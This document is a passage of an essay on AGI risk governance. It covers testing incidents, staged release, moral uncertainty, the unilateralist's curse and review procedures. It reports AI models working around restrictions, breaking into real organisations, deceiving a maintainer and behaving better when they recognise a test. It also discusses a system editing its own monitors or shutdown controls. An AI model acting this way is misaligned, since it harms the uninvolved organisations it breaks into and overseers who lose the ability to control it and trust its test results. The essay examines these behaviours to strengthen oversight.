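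The incidents led to better precautions. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to confirm that the environment is sealed, check that the task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it live. AISI now requires a positive reason for allowing internet access. In October AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, which would be a good standard for the invented company's sealed tests.

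Testing a system in a sealed environment will not keep it contained if the company then connects it to everything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions and submitting a form it should not have on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but some of these cases arose in ordinary internal use, which the invented company plans to begin in month 19.

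Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had published what went wrong. The Helsinki Declaration requires researchers to publish their results, but van de Poel left this duty out of his 16 conditions. The conditions for AGI-oriented research should include it, at least for serious failures. If the invented company waited until month 25 to report an escape in month 17, its competitors might make the same mistake during those eight months.

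### Can anyone stop the experiment?

Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, doubts that introducing a technology is an experiment. In a laboratory, the experimenter stands outside the system under study and can start, change or stop it. Nobody has that control over a whole power grid or transport network, because the system includes the laws that govern it and the people who run it, and those people may go on strike or ignore a protocol.

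The invented programme has an unusual form of this problem, because the system being studied could help run the experiment. From month 19 it would be writing research code, which could include code for the monitors and the shutdown controls unless the company prevented it. The company should keep those controls where the system cannot alter them, and have people who do not depend on the system for their work decide when to use them.

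Kroes also notes that stopping an experiment does not always restore the previous situation, and that unexpected behaviour can disable the means of stopping. His example is the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster. The company therefore has to be able to stop its system even under bad conditions. It could test this by switching the system off for a week each month without warning its researchers. If their work stopped, the company would have evidence of lock-in while it could still do something about it.

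Learning by small corrections is also difficult because, as Kroes argues, if developers redesign a technology during the experiment, it is no longer clear which version their findings apply to. A good safety record from month 19 would be little evidence about the safety of a system that the company had retrained twice by month 22. The company should keep one version fixed during each stage and repeat the main tests after any major change.

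Developers have shown that they can stop parts of their work. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Later that year, it halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble, and afterward paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. These pauses are encouraging, but each was limited and the company's other research continued, so they are weak evidence that a company would switch off a system that did most of its research while a rival kept going.

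### The people in the experiment

A clinical trial has a doctor in charge, but in an experiment on society, hundreds of participants may each assume that someone else is responsible. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection in its tests to a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built them. Van de Poel's condition on responsibility would have required Anthropic and the firm to agree in advance who would set up, monitor, adapt and stop each test. The invented company should name a person for each of these jobs and give at least one outsider the power to stop the system.

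The organisations that Claude broke into did not know they were part of a test, and neither did the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive. By van de Poel's standards, they were uninformed experimental subjects. Claude got in by simple means such as weak passwords, so those with the poorest security were the most exposed. To protect vulnerable people, the invented company would have to consider small organisations with few technical staff as well as workers who might lose their jobs. It could pay for security help before month 19 and promise in advance to cover any damage.

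Van de Poel requires democratic approval but worries that a majority could impose unacceptable sacrifices on a few, so he also requires that the people affected can influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and he adds conditions on justice. The invented company could let an outside panel help choose its tests and set its stopping rules.

Condition 13, that people can withdraw from the experiment, is harder to meet. People can avoid individual risks, such as those of nanoparticles in sunscreen, by buying something else, but they can't avoid collective risks, such as a nuclear meltdown, in this way. Customers could refuse to use the invented company's system, but they would still share the risk of extinction. No precaution by the company could change this, so the failure to meet condition 13 strengthens the case for strict containment and public approval.

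### Releasing a system in stages

Staged release is the AI industry's closest equivalent to gradual scaling. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for spam and disinformation. It first released a version about a twelfth of the size, then two larger ones in May and August. It released the full model in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

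The delay gave outside researchers nine months to study the smaller versions. However, anyone who had downloaded a version could keep it, so OpenAI could postpone the next release but not undo an earlier one. A staged release also protects the public only until someone else releases something similar, as two graduate students did in August when they published their own copy of the full model.

By 2026, developers more often controlled who could use a model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, while the related Fable 5 was generally available with additional safeguards. Anthropic could still withdraw access, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2.

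The first users in a staged release often get the least protected version. AISI and Anthropic each switched off some of the models' safeguards in their own tests to measure the models' full abilities. Having few users makes a stage safer only if the other precautions are at least as strict as they will be later. Staged sales also would not limit the danger from the invented company's internal use.

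The company should therefore start its stages in month 19, with one research project and no work on a successor. How long each stage should last depends partly on how many tasks the system completes. Suppose, for illustration, that it completes 300 supervised tasks without a serious failure. By a common statistical rule, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with that record is about 3 divided by 300, or 1%. At that rate, the company could still see about 100 serious failures if the next stage involves 10,000 tasks. To be fairly confident that the failure rate is no more than one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure. That confidence would also depend on later tasks resembling the earlier ones and on the system behaving the same way when nobody is checking.

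### When the first serious error is final

The main objection is that people cannot learn by trial and error if the first serious error kills them. Incrementalists can reply that people survive most harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation, higher energy use and break-ins, and can notice the damage and respond. It would be unreasonable to give up trial and error for these harms just because it cannot deal with extinction.

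Smaller errors might also serve as warnings before a final one. The incidents of 2026 revealed recklessness but did limited damage. When Anthropic recreated such a test in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That looks like learning from mistakes, though Anthropic does not know exactly what caused the improvement.

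Warnings of this kind may become harder to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that a still newer model, Opus 5.5, did better in their own replays partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test of its alignment. Good behaviour that depends on noticing a test does not show how a system will behave elsewhere. They left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of those replays because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to mean much.

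The number of users also matters less for some harms than for others. If a company gives its system to 1% of its customers, it can expect roughly 1% of the lost jobs or bad advice that a full release would cause. But a system might need only one copy to escape human control, so that harm could be as great in the smallest stage as in the largest. Gradual scaling would then give the company time to look for warnings without making the worst outcome any smaller. The invented company could reasonably learn how to run its paid service by trial and error from month 25, but its decision to begin internal use in month 19 must be based mainly on what it has learned before then.

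## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

An assessor who has applied every test to the invented programme will have conflicting verdicts, but the company still needs one answer. The expected-value calculation favours the launch if the system will greatly lengthen lives, and Bostrom's waiting model suggests launching soon or after a few years. But maximin favours never launching, nobody outside the company has consented, and the plan fails nine of van de Poel's conditions.

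Some of this disagreement is about facts. If two reviewers differ only because one believes the 0.5% estimate and the other the 10%, they need better evidence. Moral uncertainty is the doubt that would remain if they agreed on every fact, for example about whether a large enough benefit can justify endangering people without their consent. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that nearly everyone should have such doubts, because ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and most people are overconfident. In studies they cite, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time.

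Suppose the company could proceed with its own plan, stop, or proceed with conditions. The conditions would let training start but delay wide internal use until outsiders have tested the system and a public body has approved it. The assessor scores each option under three moral views and assigns each view a credence (degree of belief). All the numbers are invented.

| Moral view | Credence | Proceed | Proceed with conditions | Stop |
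|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare: bring about the best total result | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Rights: do not endanger people without their consent | 0.3 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Precaution: avoid the worst outcomes | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

### Following the most credible view

The simplest method is to act on the view with the highest credence. Here that is welfare, so the company should proceed, even though the assessor thinks welfare is as likely to be wrong as right and proceeding scores 0 on both of the other views.

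The result also depends on how the assessor divides up the views. Welfare includes a person-affecting version and an impersonal one. If the assessor lists them separately, with a credence of 0.25 each, rights becomes the most credible view at 0.3 and the company should stop, even though the assessor's beliefs have not changed.

Two defenders of this method, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, reply that two theories count as one only if they would never disagree about any case a person will face. MacAskill and colleagues answer that nobody would then have more than a tiny credence in any theory. They imagine someone who is 98% sure that benefits to the worse off matter more, but is unsure how much more, so she gives 1% to each of 98 versions of that view. The method would require her to follow a rival theory to which she gives only 2%.

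Choosing the option most likely to be best avoids the counting problem, but in the invented case it leaves proceeding and stopping tied at 0.5. The conditional launch gets 0, because it isn't the best option on any view. That is a strange reason to reject it, since it is a close second on two views. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor who is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options would each be permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third would be slightly wrong on both. They think she should choose the third, although she is certain it is not the best.

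### Rights as limits

Many people who believe in rights would object to scoring them at all. They would want the assessor to rule out every option that violates a right, then choose the remaining option that is best for welfare. If a rights score below 5 counts as a violation, the company may not proceed with its own plan, and the conditional launch beats stopping by 8 to 2 on welfare.

This is close to how courts and ethics committees work, and it prevents a large benefit from outweighing a serious wrong. But it gives rights complete priority even though the assessor has only 0.3 credence in them. The verdict also depends on where the assessor sets the threshold for a violation. If anything below 7.5 counts as one, stopping is the only option left.

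### Weighing the views by credence

MacAskill and colleagues would treat doubt about morality like doubt about facts. The assessor multiplies an option's score on each moral view by the probability they assign to that view, then adds up the results to get the option's "expected choiceworthiness".

- Proceed: (0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 0) = 5.0
- Proceed with conditions: (0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 7) + (0.2 × 5) = 7.1
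- Stop: (0.5 × 2) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 10) = 5.4

A moral theory is either true or false, but we can still assign it a probability, as we can with a mathematical claim. Someone who does not know whether the thousandth digit of π is a 7 can reasonably pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

The assessor does not need precise credences here. If rights and precaution keep their ratio of three to two, the conditional launch wins whenever the credence in welfare is between about 30% and 76%. Whether the conditions are binding matters more. The rights score of 7 depends on the public body being able to refuse. If the company could ignore a refusal, that score might fall to 1, and stopping would win by 5.4 to 5.3.

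### Views with no common scale

If the assessor multiplies the rights scores by ten, they become 0, 70 and 80. Within the rights view, the options keep their order and the gaps between them keep their proportions. But the totals become 5 for proceeding, 26 for the conditional launch and 27 for stopping, so stopping wins. If the assessor multiplies the welfare scores by ten instead, proceeding wins by 50 to 43.1.

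The original totals therefore gave a point of welfare the same weight as a point of rights, which neither view supports. An assessor could choose a scale that produces the verdict they want.

Even closely related theories may lack a common unit. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, count a given benefit equally whoever receives it, while prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both agree that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, but the value of saving a person doesn't give them a shared unit, because the exchange rate between the theories depends on who is saved. MacAskill and colleagues show this with a drug that gives people nine more years, measuring prioritarian value by the square root of the years lived. For a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian scale and 1 on the prioritarian scale (√25 − √16). For a 64-year-old,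 it is 9 and about 0.54. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units for the 16-year-old and about 17 for the 64-year-old.

When there is no common unit, the assessor can at least give equally credible views equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling the scores so that every view has the same highest score and the same lowest score. On a scale of 0 to 10, the invented programme's totals are then 5.0 for proceeding, 7.4 for the conditional launch and 5.0 for stopping. MacAskill and colleagues object that this method favours theories that sort almost every act into just two categories, forbidden or allowed. They prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a view's scores are spread. To do this, the assessor subtracts each view's average from its scores and divides the results by the view's standard deviation (the square root of the variance).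 The totals become −0.18, 0.36 and −0.19. Multiplying the rights scores by ten no longer changes the totals, because the division cancels it out.

Some moral views rank the options but give no measure of how much better one is than another. For these, the book uses the Borda rule, a voting method that gives an option points for each option it beats. In the invented case, the rule produces a three-way tie, because rankings do not show that, on the rights view, the conditional launch is almost as good as stopping.

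The results of these methods also depend on how the assessor lists the options. In one of the book's examples, a runaway train will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one person. Under the Borda rule, diverting it wins. But if the switch can go left or right with the same effect, and each is listed as a separate option, doing nothing wins. The assessor can prevent this by giving the two versions together the weight of one option. Otherwise, a developer could influence the verdict by submitting several nearly identical plans.

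Equal influence is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't measure how much rights matter. Someone who thinks endangering strangers is far worse than losing a benefit will object that equalising the scores hides this difference. The assessor should therefore publish the verdict under several scales. The conditional launch wins on the original scores, under Lockhart's method and under the variance method, which is better support than any single total.

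An absolute prohibition is harder to include. If proceeding scores minus infinity on the rights view, even a tiny credence in that view makes the weighted total minus infinity. But someone else may think it absolutely wrong to let patients die for lack of a cure. The total for stopping is then minus infinity too, and the totals can't rank the two options. MacAskill and colleagues admit that nobody has fully solved this problem, which also arises in decisions about facts, as in Pascal's Wager. They suggest treating absolute views as rankings only, so that a small credence in one can't override everything else.

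### The moral parliament

In 2009 Bostrom sketched a different approach, which he was developing with Ord. The assessor imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely the assessor thinks it is to be correct. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the assessor follows the result. Bostrom has since suggested that the person-affecting view behind his launch dates might be one caucus in such a parliament.

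A 100-seat parliament judging the invented programme has 50 delegates for welfare, 30 for rights and 20 for precaution. If all of them voted for their first choice, proceeding and stopping would tie at 50 votes each. Bostrom adds that the delegates should bargain as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, because otherwise a bare majority could ignore everyone else. The delegates therefore compare the conditional launch with an even chance of proceeding or stopping.

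| Delegates | Average score if they do not agree | Score for the conditional launch |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 6 | 8 |
| Rights | 4 | 7 |
| Precaution | 5 | 5 |

The welfare and rights delegates both gain from a compromise, and the precaution delegates lose nothing, though they might hold out for more, such as longer tests before month 19. Each delegate looks only at the scores on one view, so nobody has to compare welfare points with rights points. Multiplying the rights scores by ten would change the 4 and 7 to 40 and 70, and the rights delegates would still prefer the compromise.

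The weakness is that the result depends on what happens if the delegates do not agree. If the company may proceed unless someone stops it, the welfare delegates already have their 10 and have no reason to compromise. If it needs permission first, they start from 2 and have to make concessions. So the burden of proof can decide the outcome before any bargaining starts. The delegates are also imaginary, so the assessor has to guess what they would accept.

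### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers judge similar projects separately, and any of them can go ahead alone. Suppose a project is harmful and each of five developers has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, compared with 20% for a single developer. With ten developers it is 89%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this happens even if everyone is unselfish and unbiased. The average of many estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the most optimistic developer decides whether the project happens, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few would do little harm, released some,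 and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The problem resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the goods.

The figure of 67% is too high if the developers tend to make the same mistakes, as they may when they use similar methods and read the same research. If all five always erred together, the chance would be only 20%. But the model also leaves out profit and rivalry, which make wrong approvals more likely.

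Well-informed people disagree even within one company. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

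### Remedies and what they cost

Developers could begin by sharing their evidence, but they may still disagree afterwards, and some evidence is dangerous to share. A developer acting alone can instead demand a wider margin of safety, because its decision matters only if every other developer has decided against the project. In one version of the model, in which estimates typically err by one unit, two developers should each go ahead only if the project seems to be worth at least 0.54 units. With four developers, the threshold rises to 1 unit.

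The developers could also agree to follow a group decision even when they privately disagree with it. If all five in the example accept a majority vote, the chance of wrongly approving the harmful project falls from 67% to about 6%. Even letting the tallest person decide, a rule that Bostrom and colleagues discuss but do not recommend, would cut it to 20%.

However, a vote among AGI developers would leave out everyone who thought AGI too dangerous to build and so never acquired the means, so the voters would tend to be optimists. Bostrom and colleagues recognize this problem and discuss giving a vote to other competent judges, or to everyone the project would affect. They also consider excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result. In the September dispute, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies and governments to set the pace of AI development together, with more outside observers.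 That could reduce the curse if the observers can also influence decisions.

Giving everyone a veto would reverse the problem. If five regulators must all approve a beneficial project and each has a one-in-five chance of wrongly refusing, at least one will block it 67% of the time. A majority vote is a better safeguard than unanimity if wrongly blocking a project is about as bad as wrongly approving one. Wrongly approving is worse when the risk is extinction, so requiring four votes out of five may be reasonable. If each regulator also has a one-in-five chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, this rule would approve such a project less than 1% of the time, but it would refuse a good one about 26% of the time.

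Deferring to the group can also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless America's military position in Vietnam was, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends independent action and observes that people often invoke the curse to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember. They also suggest that the curse may have helped to offset scholars' excessive deference to authority in past centuries, whereas scientists now win prizes for originality.

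The objection is persuasive for publishing, criticism and whistleblowing, where people can usually recover from a mistake. It is much weaker for launching a system that might kill everyone. Any employee of the invented company should be free to reveal a danger on their own, but launching the system should require more than one person's agreement.

### Utilitarians inside AI companies

Some critics worry more about the moral views of the people making the decision than about mistaken estimates. One is Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. In his essay *Suicidal Compassion* (9 September 2026), he argues that utilitarian views inside AI companies endanger humanity because, if only total wellbeing matters, a universe full of blissful AIs could be better than one with people in it. He notes that many influential staff at leading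 developers have roots in effective altruism, a movement to do the most good that has close ties to utilitarianism. He also cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior.

Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. He worries about what they would do if they had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping open the chance of a vastly happier future. If the public voted to keep AI under human control, for example, a utilitarian employee might be tempted to release a system that could take over. He calls this an insider threat and thinks the government may eventually have to block such people's influence.

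*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, praises the essay as well informed and urges the movement to have an answer ready. The best answer starts from the fact that an AI that escapes human control is unlikely to pursue anyone's wellbeing, including its own. Utilitarians therefore have strong reasons to prevent such an escape, and to doubt that the AIs that replaced humanity would be happy or even conscious. Company leaders' fear of extinction also seems sincere. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that they gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. But he was answering the claim that the warnings are marketing, so his evidence does not show what those leaders would sacrifice to keep humanity alive.

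Moral uncertainty is another reason for a utilitarian to respect the public's vote, if they accept the argument of MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, against relying entirely on one's favourite moral theory. But if the assessor just adds up the theories' scores, the wellbeing of trillions of imagined AIs could outweigh every other view, as multiplying the welfare scores by ten did. Using a moral parliament, or scaling each theory's scores to have equal variance, would prevent this.

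The reply makes the charge less alarming but doesn't fully answer it, because some utilitarians may not have these doubts. Critch's 10% is one researcher's estimate, but even a much smaller share could matter if one person can act alone. Hendrycks would prefer AI to follow what he calls Eigenism, under which people care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. Eigenism fits how parents feel about their children, but it is a poor guide for a company whose project endangers billions of strangers.

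Screening employees for their philosophy would also be intrusive and easy to evade, and it would miss people who might release a system for money or out of loyalty to a foreign government. Limiting what any one person can do guards against all of these motives. Suppose that 50 of the invented company's employees could each release the system alone, and that each has an independent 1% chance of ever wanting to (both numbers are invented). The chance that at least one of them would want to is about 39%. If a release required three of them to act together, the chance that enough of them would want to is about 1.4%.

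## Carrying out the review of a project or model

The conditional launch did best under most ways of combining the moral views, but only if its conditions bind the company. Somebody therefore has to gather the evidence, check it, decide, and later see whether the company kept its promises. An impact assessment is a documented procedure for identifying, judging and reducing a project's effects before anyone decides on it.

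### The steps of an assessment

The assessor starts by scoping the review, which means writing down what it will cover. For the invented company, this is the whole 24-month programme and every effect listed in the register. The assessor, not the company, should set the scope.

Next, the assessor lists the people the programme could affect. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a Stanford University form for AI researchers who apply for grants. Applicants answer questions about the society they have in mind, groups within it that may face more danger, and the rest of the world. The invented company's list would include its own programmers, organisations with weak computer security, patients waiting for treatments, and people in countries where it will never sell anything. The assessor should talk to some of them. A small charity, for example, knows better than the company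 how long the charity would take to notice a break-in to its computers.

The assessor then rates the severity and likelihood of each effect, often by scoring both from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. For example, a likelihood of 1 could mean less than 1%, 2 could mean 1% to 10%, and 5 almost certain.

| Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs for programmers | 2 | 5 | 10 |
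| Break-in at another organisation during tests | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Theft of the system by criminals | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Loss of control that kills everyone | 5 | 1 or 2 | 5 or 10 |

Extinction ranks last using the reviewers' lowest estimate and ties with lost programming jobs using their highest. The scores only rank the effects, but multiplying them treats the death of everyone as two and a half times as bad as a fall in programming jobs. An assessor can still use such a table to sort minor effects, but anything with a severity of 5 should get a full review however unlikely it seems, with its probability range written out.

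For each serious effect, the assessor chooses measures to prevent it, reduce it or compensate for it. Each measure needs a person responsible, a date and a test. A promised safeguard has not yet reduced the risk, so if the company says that its shutdown controls will cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, the assessor should keep 10% on the register until outsiders have tried to defeat the controls.

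Independent reviewers then check the work. They need to see the raw evidence as well as the company's summary, and they should be free to publish their own conclusions. The redactions in METR's review of Anthropic show how hard this can be even when a company cooperates.

The decision should be a written approval, refusal or conditional approval that names the people who made it and records what they did about any question the reviewers left open. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, but added that these risks needed further research. Häggström points out that OpenAI released the model anyway.

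Follow-up is the easiest step to skip because the company already has its approval. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) complain that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and propose also reviewing research afterwards. In month 21, the invented company's assessor could compare the predicted number of unauthorised actions with the actual number and reopen the decision if the prediction was badly wrong.

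### What existing reviewers can refuse

Few existing procedures include all these steps. American universities have institutional review boards, which must approve research on people. But under the federal rule that governs them, quoted in Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board could therefore stop a study that mistreated its volunteers, but could not consider whether the resulting algorithm might put millions of people out of work.

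Other procedures do look at effects on society. Stanford includes a review in its grant process, and the AI conference NeurIPS includes one in its publication process. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) apply to developers of the most advanced models, and several of those developers also have their own safety frameworks.

| Procedure | When it acts | Who judges | What they can refuse |
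|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | Before research on people begins | A board at the institution | The study, but not for its long-range effects |
| Stanford's review | Before the grant is paid | A faculty panel advises, the funder decides | The grant |
| NeurIPS | After the research is finished | The conference's reviewers | Publication at the conference |
| EU AI Act | From development onwards, for models within its scope | The developer, then the EU's AI Office | Sale in the EU |
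| SB 53 | When developers publish plans or report incidents | The developer, then the state's attorney general | Nothing, but violations can lead to fines |
| Company framework | Mainly before release | The company | Its own release |

None of these gives a public body clear power to refuse a training run.

### Before the money arrives

Stanford began its Ethics and Society Review in 2020. Applicants for certain AI grants describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. The funder first picks proposals on scientific merit, then sends them to a panel of professors from departments as different as medicine, history and computer science. At least two panelists read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a contrasting field. If these panelists have concerns, the researchers have to respond, and they receive no money until the process is over. The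 panel can recommend against funding, but the funder insisted on keeping the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues that came up in the 35 small proposals.

| Issue | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where panellists added it |
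|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an institutional review board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Including affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society generally | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panellists raised at least one new issue with 26 of the 35 proposals, which is good evidence that researchers miss things when they review their own work. One team working on stress sensors for offices recognised that oppressive employers might misuse them, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specifics, and the team agreed to explain the design's privacy protections in all its papers about the sensors.

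Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey. There were apparently 26 of them, judging by the percentages. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all 26 would go through it again (87% to 100%). Michael Bernstein, one of the founders, says in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that he had expected complaints about red tape. But among researchers whom the panel had not asked to respond further, 37% would take part again only if they had to.

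The 58% is probably a generous estimate of how much research changed. In follow-up interviews with 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One team reorganised its whole project around privacy. Six other researchers expected the review to shape their work later. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, a third of the projects did not answer the survey, and a few people had applied for the grants partly because of the review.

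By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reports that bias came up in 80% of its projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequality in 60%, privacy in 45% and errors by the AI tool in 34%.

The organisers also improved the questions on the application form. Early applicants often named a risk but argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing it. Other applicants found the form too vague, so it now lists common risks and questions to consider. These prompts helped one team realise that its software for predicting the toxicity of new chemicals could help someone invent poisons. The team consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The panel then began work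 on a general framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Such a review is hard to expand. David Magnus, another founder, said that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme used a kind of triage. As *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes, applicants filled in a checklist, at least two outside experts screened the proposals that needed it, and only serious or complex cases got a full assessment.

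A large AI company does not need a university grant, so Stanford could not delay its funding. But Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before granting other resources, such as permission to hire. The invented company's board could withhold computing time for training until a review was complete. The board would still be judging its own project, but it would do so before spending the money.

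### After the research is done

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 of them. They averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. Some authors had clearly thought hard about the question, but statements tended to discuss benefits more than harms.

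*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports a close reading of 300 of the statements. Efficiency appeared in 30% of them, bias or fairness in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on work in 6%. Many treated efficiency as a benefit without explaining how it would help anyone. Some were almost entirely positive, with a brief warning about misuse near the end. Others repeated a sentence from the conference's instructions, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

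That was only the first year, with little guidance and few examples, so it does not show that such statements can never work. NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021. Under its current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors should still consider possible harms to society but do not need a separate section on them. The conference will reject a paper without a checklist, but answering "no" is not generally a reason for rejection, according to the instructions reproduced in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), a paper on fusion reactors. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) calls the checklist long and tedious and argues that it makes ethics look like bureaucracy.

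NeurIPS also has ethics reviewers, who look mainly at papers the ordinary reviewers have flagged. They can only advise. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) says the programme committee rarely rejects papers for gross violations of its ethics code.

Flagging a paper seems to have little effect on the research itself. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) studied ICLR, another leading AI conference, which publishes its reviews. It found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that were resubmitted elsewhere after rejection or withdrawal. In 217, nothing related to the concern had changed. In another 153, the changes were mainly to the wording. Only 76, or 17%, had different methods or procedures, such as new safety tests or restricted access to data.

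Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected. The study may underestimate the effect of flags because it could not include abandoned projects, but it also could not establish whether flags caused the changes it found. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethics before the research is complete. AGI developers would need a similar rule requiring them to tell regulators if another country had already refused the programme.

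### Laws for the most advanced models

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Most of the companies concerned have signed the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which explains how to meet these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

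Companies that follow the Code imagine how each risk might come about, model how events would unfold, and test whether the AI could do what the scenario requires of it. They then estimate the probability and severity of the harm and compare the result with limits set in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that these limits must be measurable.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*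 that it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use its stronger powers if those are not enough. This may get information from companies faster than a legal fight would, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the AI Office is being firm.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on publicity. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers of advanced models must publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. But the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework, according to the legal news site JD Supra. If the invented company had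 a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

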